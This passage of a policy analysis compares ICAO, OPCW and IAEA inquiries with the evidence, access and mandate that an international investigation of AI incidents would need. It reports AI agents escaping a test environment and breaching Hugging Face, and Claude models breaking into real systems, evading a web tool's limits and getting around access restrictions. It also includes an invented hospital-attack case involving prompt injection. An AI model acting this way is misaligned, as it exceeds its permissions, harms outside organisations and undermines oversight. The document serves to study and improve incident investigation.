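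Because the Soviet Union ratified Article 3 *bis* and Russia is still a party, Australia and the Netherlands could rely on it 35 years later in the case over Flight MH17, which they won before the Council in 2025. This is the clearest legal effect of the amendment so far, but it resulted much more from the outrage over Flight 007 than from anything ICAO's investigators found.

### Interception rules and manuals

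After the first Flight 007 inquiry, ICAO also reviewed its technical rules on intercepting civil aircraft. It amended four annexes to the Chicago Convention (on the rules of the air, aircraft operation, communications and air traffic services) and two sets of more detailed procedures. The annex changes became applicable in November 1986. In 1984 ICAO had already published a manual to guide states on interception.

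The inquiry probably contributed to this work, but it was not the only source. The Council had approved technical studies on the same day it ordered the inquiry. The inquiry's report was also a poor guide to which procedures had failed, because the Soviet communications were missing. The amended annexes had been applicable for more than six years when ICAO learned in 1993 that nobody had tried to call the airliner by radio.

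The link between the inquiry and later changes is closer for Iran Air 655. In 1990, ICAO published a second edition of its interception manual, which brought together all of ICAO's rules and recommendations on interception. It also published a new manual on military activities that could endanger civil aircraft, the subject of most of the investigators' recommendations.

When the ICAO Council ordered the inquiry on 14 July 1988, it also told its President and the Secretary General to work on civil and military coordination, better air routes and possible changes to ICAO's standards. Members evidently suspected that coordination was a problem before anyone had investigated, and the inquiry added the details. The Air Navigation Commission then saw little need for new rules, so the new manual, which is guidance and does not bind states, mostly explained how to apply existing ones.

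Augustin thought ICAO had been more successful with technical rules than with Article 3 *bis*, and wrote that member states universally respected and accepted the technical rules. States do seem to have accepted them, but "respected" is too generous, because two years before he wrote, ICAO had found that Cuba ignored its own published interception procedures.

### Payments for the victims

The United States promised money to the families of Flight 655's victims months before ICAO reported. In its pleadings to the International Court of Justice, it said it had announced the payments immediately after the shootdown. A US Department of Justice legal opinion described the planned payments as *ex gratia*, meaning the government offered them for humanitarian reasons without accepting that it owed anything. The opinion noted that Iran might still bring a claim for the aircraft.

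Iran sued on 17 May 1989, two months after the Council declined to condemn the United States. According to the International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, Iran complained about the destruction of the airliner, the United States' refusal to compensate Iran, and its continuing interference with aviation in the Gulf. The United States told the court that Iran had sued because it was unhappy with how ICAO and the UN had responded. This is plausible, and if true, the Council's mild resolution helped cause the lawsuit.

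Both governments quoted the ICAO report, but they argued mainly about whether the court could hear the case. The United States said that the Montreal Convention, one of the treaties Iran relied on, dealt with crimes by individuals and not with armed forces in combat. Iran replied that the treaty's phrase "any person" included agents of a state, and that the two countries had not been in an armed conflict. The United States also objected that Iran had not tried to negotiate, and Iran answered that the United States had refused to deal with it. ICAO's account of what had happened aboard the Vincennes could not settle most of these questions.

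The court never ruled on them. In August 1994 the two governments told it they were negotiating and asked it to postpone the hearings, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). They settled on 9 February 1996, and the court removed the case from its list on 22 February.

The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, but less than half was for the shootdown's victims. Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, $61.8 million went to the heirs of the 248 Iranians who died, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The agreement did not cover the other 42 people aboard. The remaining $70 million was part of a wider deal on cases at the Iran-US Claims Tribunal, which the two countries had set up in 1981 to settle claims arising from the Iranian revolution and the hostage crisis. A document filed with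 the Iran-US Claims Tribunal (1996) shows that the total was not all new money, since it included the balance of an existing account and funds formerly held at a Philadelphia bank.

The governments described the deal differently. Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* reported that the State Department said no American money would go to Iran's government. Tehran announced the deal as a payment to Iran, and The Independent's *Iran compensated for downing of plane* cited Iran's government news agency as saying $30 million was for the lost aircraft. The settlement agreement specifies no sum for the aircraft. It records American regret without admitting liability, rules out using the settlement as a legal precedent and does not mention ICAO's report. The report may have narrowed the dispute by giving both sides an agreed timeline, but there is no direct evidence that it affected the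 settlement amount.

Families of Flight 007's passengers sued Korean Air Lines in the United States. In 1989 a jury in Washington found the crew guilty of wilful misconduct, which lifted the limit on damages of $75,000 per passenger under the Warsaw Convention, the treaty on airlines' liability. An appeals court upheld that finding but struck out $50 million in punitive damages, as the US Supreme Court recounted in *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* (1996). The verdict came almost four years before ICAO's second report. Data from the flight recorders later suggested that the crew had never noticed their mistake, which would probably have made wilful misconduct harder to prove.

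### Sanctions on Belarus

Several governments punished Belarus well before ICAO had any findings. The European Union closed its airspace to Belarusian airlines on 4 June 2021, eight days after the Council ordered the inquiry. European airlines also stopped flying over Belarus. Pozirk's *Warsaw judge orders arrests of three Belarusians over 2021 Ryanair forced landing* links both measures to the diversion. The United States imposed sanctions that August, and The Independent reported that the White House mentioned the forced landing when imposing them. ICAO's investigators were still travelling to interview witnesses that month.

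The inquiry may have made it easier for governments to keep the sanctions, since its account was more credible than their own accusations. This is hard to test, because Belarus's support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave governments another strong reason to keep them.

The United States has since relaxed its measures without waiting for Belarus to satisfy ICAO. At the end of October 2026, the chief executive of Belavia, the Belarusian national airline, announced that the US Commerce Department had licensed Boeing to work directly with the airline. He said this would let Belavia obtain parts and software and negotiate for new aircraft, and that the United States had lifted its sanctions on the airline a year earlier, according to REFORM.news' *Belavia Receives US Approval for Direct Purchases of Boeing Aircraft and Parts* (2026). He credited talks between Belarus's ruler,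 Alexander Lukashenko, and an American delegation.

BFM.ru's *Boeing возобновляет сотрудничество с белорусской «Белавиа»* (2026) noted that the European measures remain in place. The head of Belarus's aviation department said in late October that official talks on lifting them had not begun, according to ПРАЙМ's *Белоруссия пока не ведет переговоры о снятии санкций с гражданской авиации* (2026). So governments that had access to the same ICAO report have made opposite choices, and politics explains the difference better than the report's findings do.

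### The criminal cases

American prosecutors charged four Belarusian officials with conspiracy to commit aircraft piracy on 20 January 2022. JURIST's *US charges Belarus officials with aircraft piracy for Ryanair flight diversion* (2022) explains that the prosecutors claimed jurisdiction because four US citizens were on the flight. ICAO had sent its first report to member states only three days earlier, so the report is very unlikely to have prompted the charges.

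Lithuania opened a criminal investigation on the day of the diversion, and Poland opened one the next day. Their joint team interviewed passengers and crew and collected recordings and photographs. *Three Belarusian nationals charged for forcing Polish plane to land* (2024), from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, describes how the two countries also used investigation orders in Bulgaria, Greece and Romania and requested legal assistance from Switzerland, Norway and the United States. ICAO had no such legal tools, and evidence went mainly from the criminal investigations to ICAO, including the Swiss email records that Lithuania passed on.

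In September 2024, a Warsaw court ordered the arrest of three men: the former head of the Belarusian air navigation agency, a senior air traffic controller and a KGB officer. They face up to 12 years in prison, according to Pozirk. ABC News' *Poland charges 3 Belarusians who forced the diversion of a plane* reported that the case rested on the aircraft's recorders and on testimony from the pilots and other witnesses. Notes from Poland's *Poland seeks arrest of Belarusian officials for 2021 diversion of plane* (2024) reported that Polish media gave the controller who had fled to Poland much of the credit for identifying the suspects. Eurojust's description of the evidence does not mention ICAO's report.

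Unlike ICAO's investigators, the Polish prosecutors named suspects. But the suspects were not in Poland, so the prosecutors could not present the charges to them, and no court has yet tested the evidence at trial. Lithuania closed its own case in October 2025 to avoid prosecuting the same crime twice, leaving the matter to Poland, according to LRT's *Lithuania ends investigation into 2021 Ryanair plane hijacking in Belarus* (2025).

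The two passengers Belarus arrested are free, but ICAO probably had little to do with it. Belarus sentenced Sofia Sapega to six years in May 2022 and Roman Protasevich to eight in May 2023, according to LRT. Lukashenko pardoned Protasevich the same month and Sapega in June 2023. Meduza's *‘I went to prison while he played video games’* (2026) attributes Sapega's pardon to pressure from Moscow, since she is a Russian citizen. Both had cooperated with Belarusian investigators, and Protasevich became a voice of government propaganda.

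### From ICAO to the Security Council and back

Of the developments that followed the inquiries, ICAO most directly influenced the Security Council briefing of 31 October 2022. The ICAO Council had decided in July to send its investigators' report to the UN Secretary-General. Albania, France, Britain and the United States asked for the briefing after the ICAO Assembly condemned Belarus, and Salvatore Sciacchitano, the President of the ICAO Council, delivered it.

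When ICAO's Council President briefed the UN Security Council, he could draw on a detailed international investigation, which carried more weight than accusations from Belarus's opponents. But ICAO's *Council President presents briefing to UN Security Council on the forced landing* (2022) overstates what the investigators established. It says their final report concluded that senior Belarusian officials orchestrated the diversion, although the reference to senior officials came from the ICAO Council. The meeting led to no Security Council measures against Belarus, and Russia could have vetoed any that were proposed.

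The air traffic control industry also responded to the inquiry's findings, though only with a statement. Two days after the Council's decision in July 2022, the industry body CANSO (2022) expressed concern about the political use of controllers and warned that such actions would undermine pilots' trust in them.

In June 2025 the Council noted that Belarus had not informed it of any steps to remedy the breach, according to ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2025). The Council asked that autumn's Assembly to confirm that the 2022 resolution remained in force.

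The Assembly's executive committee agreed to recommend this. ICAO's *Executive Committee Report* (2025) records that a large majority of speakers supported it, while a few delegations questioned whether the three-year-old resolution was still valid or complained that ICAO was becoming political. One delegation disputed the chair's summary and asked for a secret ballot. The chair treated this as an appeal against his ruling, put it to a show of hands and won easily. Some delegations then complained that the committee had broken the Assembly's rules.

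### Penalties that ICAO did not impose

ICAO did not fine a government, suspend its vote or ban its airlines after any of the three events. Article 87 of the Chicago Convention requires states to close their airspace to an airline if the Council decides that the airline is not complying with a final decision. Article 88 requires the Assembly to suspend the voting power of a state found to be in default. But both articles belong to the chapter on disputes, so they apply to cases under Article 84, and none of the three inquiries was part of such a case.

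Belarus therefore kept the ordinary rights of a member. It attended the 2025 Assembly and complained about "unilateral restrictive measures" against certain states, according to its government's article *Belarus speaks against politicized bans in civil aviation* (Belarus.by, 2025). ICAO could embarrass Belarus over the diversion, but only other governments could impose economic penalties.

### Whether governments behaved differently

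States have continued to shoot down civil aircraft. The United States shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, four years after the Assembly adopted Article 3 *bis*. Cuba shot down civil aircraft in 1996, after ICAO had published three reports on earlier shootdowns and two manuals on interception. A missile destroyed Flight MH17 in 2014. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard.

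These cases alone cannot show that ICAO's findings had no effect on later conduct, because a list of shootdowns leaves out every occasion when armed forces held their fire. Cuba had complained of repeated airspace violations before it shot anyone down, and American ships had challenged many aircraft in the Gulf before one of them shot down Flight 655. To detect a change, researchers would have to allow for growing air traffic and different wars, and they would need to know how often such encounters ended in an attack before and after each inquiry, which armed forces rarely disclose.

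Shootdowns are also a poor measure because many of them are mistakes. The Soviet and American commanders both thought they were attacking military aircraft. Even if a government fully accepted that it must never attack an airliner, a frightened crew could still misread a screen and shoot one down. Changes in how forces identify aircraft would be more informative, particularly if officials cited ICAO's findings as the reason. For example, a navy might fit its ships with radios that can pick up civil air traffic controllers' transmissions because ICAO found that the Vincennes could not.

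The absence of another diversion like Ryanair's would also prove little, because European airlines stopped flying over Belarus within weeks and Belarusian controllers have had far fewer chances to repeat it.

ICAO's warnings about satellite navigation are a better test, because the same state received them repeatedly for the same conduct. The Council took decisions about interference from North Korea with navigation signals in 2012, 2016, 2024 and March 2025. The interference continued, and in 2025 the Assembly condemned both North Korea and Russia for it, as Asian Aviation's *ICAO Assembly News in Brief* reported. This is fairly good evidence that ICAO's criticism does not restrain a government that has already decided to ignore it. It is weaker evidence about other governments, because North Korea has less reputation to protect than most states and the warnings did not follow a fact-finding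 investigation like those into the three flights.

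## The evidence and access an AI inquiry would need

Most of the gaps in ICAO's inquiries involved evidence that a government had hidden, edited or allowed to expire within days. ICAO also found that air traffic staff in Minsk had often used mobile phones and messaging apps, which left no recordings, so for some critical conversations it had only people's memories, notes and later statements.

Investigators of an AI incident would therefore need original records, or a way to check copies against the originals. Within days of the incident, somebody would have to stop those records from being deleted, on private phones as well as official systems. Investigators should also get as much evidence as they can from companies and countries that the accused government does not control, because that government can refuse to help. Belarus, for example, could not withhold the Swiss and Ukrainian records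 of the Ryanair diversion.

### The records and who holds them

Serious AI incidents are likely to involve agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands on a computer. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported one such incident, in which models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

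When an agent acts, its model writes a structured request called a tool call. Software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. If the model runs on its developer's service, the request and result pass through the developer's computers. In the table, the operator is the organisation that runs the agent.

| Record | What investigators could learn from it | Who usually holds it |
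|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What people asked for, and what the model wrote | Operator and developer |
| Tool-call logs | Each action the agent requested, with its time and result | Operator and developer |
| Exact model version | Which model to test | Developer |
| System instructions | The standing orders the operator gave the model | Operator and developer |
| Safeguard settings | Which filters and blocks were switched on | Operator and developer |
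| Monitoring alerts | What automated monitors flagged, and who saw the warning | Operator and developer |
| Cloud and network records | Which account, machine and internet address took part | Cloud company, network operators and victim |
| Staff messages | What people intended and knew | Operator, messaging companies and the staff themselves |

The developer has much less evidence if the operator downloads a model and runs it on its own computers. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, because the developer has published the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The operator then has the only copies of the prompts and tool calls, as the Soviet Union had the only copies of its radar recordings.

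Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators should give more weight to what a model did than to this written reasoning, although it might seem as useful as a cockpit voice recording. In July 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A mistake in the set-up had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic said at first that Claude seemed to have believed it was in a simulation, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was. In September, the company withdrew that explanation after a closer study found that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards the simulation theory despite considerable evidence against it.

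### Running the model again

An inquiry that tests an account of an AI incident by giving the same model the same task may not reproduce the event. A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is and usually picks one partly at random. One different word early in a task can lead to a different command hours later, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The surroundings also change, since the victim repairs the flaw, websites get new content, and the developer may have updated the safeguards.

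The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and had it attempt a cybersecurity exercise 43 times. In nine of those runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

If every run had the same 9-in-43 chance of going wrong, a single rerun would look harmless 79% of the time. The chance that *n* reruns all look harmless is (34/43)^*n*, which is still 31% after five reruns and first falls below 5% after thirteen. For behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, investigators would need about 3,000 reruns to reach the same 5% threshold. A government's truthful announcement that it had rerun its agent five times without any trouble would therefore prove very little.

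Reruns can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it was. In one of the July incidents, an internal Anthropic model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the saved record, the model continued the attack in most reruns. An inquiry would need the original log to establish that the model had stopped.

Reruns are more useful for finding out why a model acted. Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 partway through its incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the system was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These results are good evidence of recklessness, but the experiment required a full log and the exact model.

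### An invented case: the hospital network

Suppose Country A's cyber agency uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in software that the country's ministries buy. The agency rents the model from a developer and a computer from a cloud company, both in Country C. One night the agent follows a software supplier's maintenance connection into a hospital network in Country B.

| Time on 3 March (UTC) | Event | Records outside Country A |
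|---|---|---|
| 01:57 | Someone logs in to the agency's cloud account and starts a machine | Cloud company's login records |
| 01:58 | The agent receives its task | Developer's prompt log |
| 02:41 | The agent connects to the hospital | Hospital's firewall log, developer's tool-call log |
| 02:43 | The developer's monitoring system sends the agency a warning | Developer's alert log |
| 02:49 | Someone using an official's login dismisses the warning | Developer's alert log |
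| 02:52 | The agent changes passwords on a hospital server | Hospital's server log, developer's tool-call log |
| 02:55 | Wards lose access to patient records | Hospital's incident log |
| 03:31 | The agent's session ends | Developer's prompt log |

On 5 March, Country A blames an outside hacker. It says that its staff finished work at 02:15, that the hacker began using a stolen access key at 02:30, and that nobody at the agency knew about the attack until the morning.

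The hospital's firewall log contains the internet address the attack came from, and the cloud company can link this address to the agency's machine. But this evidence fits both accounts, because a hacker with stolen credentials might have used the same machine.

The developer's logs are more informative. If Country A is right, they should contain a new session starting at about 02:30, probably from an unfamiliar address and with different instructions. A single session from 01:58 to 03:31, in which the agent finds the hospital while working on the agency's own task, would be very hard to reconcile with the hacker story. The dismissed warning would also contradict the claim that nobody knew, especially if the login came from the agency's offices.

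The logs might support Country A in a way it had not suggested, by showing that a hacker planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent read (prompt injection). The developer's log would contain the planted text, because the model has to receive text to follow it. In that case an outsider would have caused the attack, but the agency would still have to explain why its agent could reach a hospital and why someone dismissed the warning.

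Investigators could check the logs against each other. If the developer recorded a request to change passwords at 02:52:10, the hospital's server should have recorded the change a moment later. A forger would have to alter records at two organisations in two countries.

A hacker who had taken over an official's computer would look just like that official to the companies in Country C, so investigators could not rule this out from the outside records alone. They would also need the computer, the building's entry records and interviews with staff, all of which are in Country A. They would need much the same evidence to establish whether anyone had meant to harm the hospital.

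Now suppose the companies delete their logs after seven days. The hospital spends the first few days restoring its systems and does not trace the address until 8 March. Country B asks for an international inquiry the next day, and the companies delete the logs on 10 March. Of ICAO's inquiries into the three flights, only the Ryanair one began within seven days of the incident.

Investigators would lose the prompts, the tool calls, the dismissed warning and the cloud login. The hospital's logs would survive if its staff had saved them, and billing records might link the machine to the agency. So the inquiry could show whose machine the attack came from, but probably not who was instructing the agent, which is the point in dispute. Country A could cause this loss by delaying for a week, without destroying anything.

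Discovery can take much longer than this. In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts (saved records of what a model wrote and did), had missed it. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If it had kept logs for only seven days, it would have had no transcripts from January to search.

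### How developers and outsiders investigate now

At present the developer is often the first investigator. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude doing things on real websites that nobody had intended. The company sorted the behaviour into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
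- submitting a sensitive form that it should not have submitted
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

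A company has little to gain from inventing such a report, so its admissions are credible. Its judgement that the harm was minimal is harder to rely on. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, at their request and to avoid exposing their weaknesses. These are good reasons, but without that information outsiders cannot check how serious the cases were. An independent investigator could have read the full logs, spoken to the agencies and still kept their names out of the published report.

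METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had much better access. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and took no payment. They were studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research rather than investigating an incident. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which included data on training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

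The public received much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions and disclose whether a finding depended on them. These disclosures are better than an unexplained gap because readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

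Another document shows why access to the unredacted version matters. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two, a difference that nobody with only the public version could have noticed. METR, which drew on the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

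METR had weaker terms for an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but an inquiry could not accept a veto, because the public might never learn of a blocked report.

METR's agreement to investigate the four hacking incidents is closer to what an inquiry would need. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR has also published a brief investigation of how the agents behaved when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face.

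All of this access depends on a company's consent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes evaluators working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. That is convenient when the company wants the work done, but investigators who suspected the company of hiding something would need a way to check that they were seeing everything. A government agency under suspicion would probably offer less access than Anthropic did.

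### Preserving the evidence

A preservation order requires whoever holds a record to keep it, but does not yet require them to hand it over. Governments and companies have less reason to resist this than a demand for access, so an order could be issued while they are still arguing about the inquiry itself.

In the hospital case, the orders should go to the developer, the cloud company, the network operators and the hospital as well as to Country A. They should cover the agency's whole account for some weeks before and after the attack, because a hacker might have gained access long before using it. They should also cover the exact model, its safeguard settings and any work messages on private phones.

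An international body can order a company to do this only if national law gives the order force. The countries where the main developers and cloud companies are based would have to agree in advance to issue such orders, ideally within a day of a request from an affected state. If Country C had made that agreement, it could have had the developer's logs saved despite Country A's refusal.

Orders are useless once the logs are gone, so companies would also have to keep logs for a minimum period. Thirty days would be enough if an inquiry began as quickly as ICAO's first ones into the three flights, but not for an incident that nobody notices for seven months. A year seems reasonable for the tool-call logs of agents that can act on outside systems. Companies could delete logs of ordinary chat conversations much sooner, because those conversations do not change anything on someone else's computer.

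Investigators must also be able to tell whether someone has edited a log. Unlike the Flight 007 tapes, a text file may have no physical marks to examine. Each company could compute a hash of its logs every day and deposit it with an independent body. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The independent body would learn nothing about the contents, but investigators could later recompute the code and compare it with the deposited one. This would not reveal a false entry made before the deposit or recover a deleted file.

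After a serious incident, the record holders should therefore deposit full encrypted copies too. They could divide the decryption key between the depositary and another body so that neither could read the files alone. The depositary would need strong security, because it would attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A store of evidence from several developers and governments would be a more valuable target, which is a reason to keep full copies only for actual incidents.

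### Examining secrets and protecting witnesses

The supervised read-out of the Flight 007 tapes in 1993 is a good precedent for handling secret material. For an AI incident, investigators could work in a secure facility in a neutral country, on computers with no outside connection. The developer would probably refuse to let a model this valuable leave its building, so investigators might have to test it there, after checking its hash to confirm that it is the right model.

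Governments could send observers to check that nobody tampered with the evidence, but observers should not automatically see everything in it. In the hospital case, Country B has a right to know who attacked its hospital, but not to learn every weakness the agent found in Country A's software.

The inquiry should let the company or government propose redactions, but an independent person should decide any disputes over them. It should also follow METR's practice of telling readers what kind of evidence is missing and whether a conclusion depends on it.

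People may be the only source for what an agency intended, and their employers may pressure them, as the Minsk controller's did. An AI inquiry should give staff a confidential way to contact it directly and should interview them without their employer present. It should keep their names out of the report but record them privately, along with any help or protection they receive, so that reviewers can later assess how reliable the witnesses were.

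Companies can release employees from confidentiality agreements, as Anthropic did for METR's investigation. Officials who testify are in more danger, because disclosing state secrets is a crime in most countries and their own government is unlikely to grant them immunity. Other states would have to promise in advance to shelter such witnesses and not extradite them. The accused government would say, as Belarus did, that the witness was serving a hostile country. The inquiry's best response is to rely on testimony mainly where it matches records the witness could not have altered.

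### Trade secrets, state secrets and privacy

Developers will object that investigators could expose valuable information to competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company cannot publish, and adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. But to find out who attacked a hospital, investigators mostly need one customer's logs, which contain little about how the developer trained the model. To find out why the model behaved as it did, they would need more information, which they could examine in the secure facility.

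The drawback of secure examination is that the public has to trust people who have seen evidence it cannot see. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. This is a good reason to publish whatever does not have to be secret. Developers can sometimes publish a great deal, as Anthropic did when it released the transcript of Claude Mythos 5's incident for others to study.

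A legislature may also be able to force a company to hand over its files. Mowshowitz supported the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence behind METR's assessment. A subpoena could work against an American company, but it would not help a foreign hospital if Congress did not want to embarrass an American agency.

National security is a harder objection, because a government can refuse to cooperate and might have a good reason to. An agent's instructions can reveal which weaknesses an intelligence service knows about. Investigators could ask narrower questions. Country A might withhold the instructions but let examiners whom both sides trust confirm whether the agency's session was still open at 02:41. If it refused that too, the inquiry could report the refusal and rely on records from other countries. It should not treat the refusal as proof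 of guilt, but if logs contradict an unsupported claim about a hacker, it should give the logs more weight.

The main privacy risk is to people who had nothing to do with the incident. A hospital's logs may contain patients' names, and a developer's logs contain what many other customers have typed. Keeping these records longer also gives thieves more to steal. Investigators can limit the intrusion by requesting one account's records over a fixed period and having the hospital mask patient details. They can often start with times and addresses and ask for the contents later, only if needed. Belarus withheld phone records on privacy grounds. An AI inquiry would need a rule, agreed before any incident, that privacy law can restrict who sees such records but cannot justify deleting them.

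## The mandate and decision process an AI inquiry would need

As of December 2026, no international body has a standing mandate to investigate AI incidents. If Country B asked for an inquiry into the attack on its hospital, the United Nations could set one up, but governments would first have to agree on who appoints the investigators, what they may conclude and who sees the report. The companies' logs might expire in the meantime.

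### What existing bodies can do

The UN already has a group of 40 AI experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its September 2026 study, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examines how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, and did not gather its own evidence.

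The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) tasks the panel with synthesising and analysing existing research without prescribing policy, and gives it no power to demand logs or question staff. It also restricts the panel to non-military AI, so a cyber agency accused of attacking a hospital would probably say that its work was military.

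A network of national AI institutes has more practical expertise. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network works on how to test AI systems and does not investigate incidents.

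The institutes can also have a conflict of interest. In July 2026 the British institute, a government body, had to investigate its own cybersecurity exercise, the one in which Claude Mythos 5 affected outsiders. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs across several models. The institute was prompt and fairly open, containing the incident within about an hour of discovering it and publishing its account a week later.

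Existing treaty bodies could investigate an AI incident only if it involved a subject their treaties cover. ICAO, for example, could act if an AI agent endangered airliners. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves oversight to national authorities and does not provide for international investigators.

National and regional rules leave gaps too. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that California officials thought the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable under EU law but warns that future incidents may not be.

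Companies therefore still decide much of what the public learns, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*. OpenAI itself engaged METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to assess its agents' behaviour. METR made clear that its review would be brief and not a full root-cause investigation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

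Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts want a new US federal agency to investigate such incidents. The agency could do for AI what national accident investigators do for aviation, but it would be badly placed to investigate another part of the US government.

### Chemical weapons: the power to name a culprit

Two treaty bodies in other fields have stronger powers than ICAO. One is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose staff are allowed to say who carried out an attack.

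They could not always do this. During the war in Syria, an OPCW fact-finding mission established whether anyone had used chemical weapons, and a separate body, which the UN Security Council created in 2015, identified the perpetrators. It blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, including one with sarin in April 2017. The Security Council then failed to renew that body's mandate. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports that Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed several attempts to restart independent investigations.

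Britain instead took the matter to the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign blame, more than the required two-thirds majority, according to the Oman Observer's *OPCW can now identify users of toxic arms* (2018). Russia, Iran and Syria were among those voting against. The organisation then set up its Investigation and Identification Team.

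The legal basis was about as thin as ICAO's. OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the text of the decision, relies on general articles under which member states oversee the Chemical Weapons Convention and review compliance with it. None of the articles it cites expressly mentions identifying perpetrators. In a statement from its embassy in Nepal (2018), Russia called the decision unlawful and argued that attribution belongs to the Security Council's power to coerce states. That argument is unconvincing because a finding does not force a state to do anything. Russia's stronger objection was that states had not accepted this arrangement when they joined the convention.

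The decision put no new duty on Syria to admit the team, and the Syrian government refused to cooperate. The team still concluded in 2020 that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria had used chemical weapons in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. HSToday reported that the OPCW's Executive Council then voted to condemn the attacks. A team can attribute an attack without entering the accused state, although in this case the finding came about three years after the attacks.

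### Nuclear inspections: the right to enter

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a stronger right of access. Its safeguards agreements let it check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under Article 73 of its agreement with North Korea, it may carry out a special inspection, beyond its routine visits, if the information North Korea provides is inadequate. If North Korea objects, the agency's Board of Governors can decide under Article 18 that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the country to grant it without delay.

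The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes the agency's attempt to do this in North Korea. The country said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in only one campaign, in 1990, but the agency's samples did not fit that account. Agency officials suspected that two sites held nuclear waste that could help explain the difference. They had briefly visited one, which looked like a one-storey building, and later learned that it had another level underground.

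The Director General asked for access to both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and that the agency had used another country's information. The Board called for access on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which the inspections depended. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported the breach to the UN Security Council.

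In May, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but still refused the special inspection. By September it was demanding that the IAEA cancel its resolutions and hold the responsible staff to account, according to the agency's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993).

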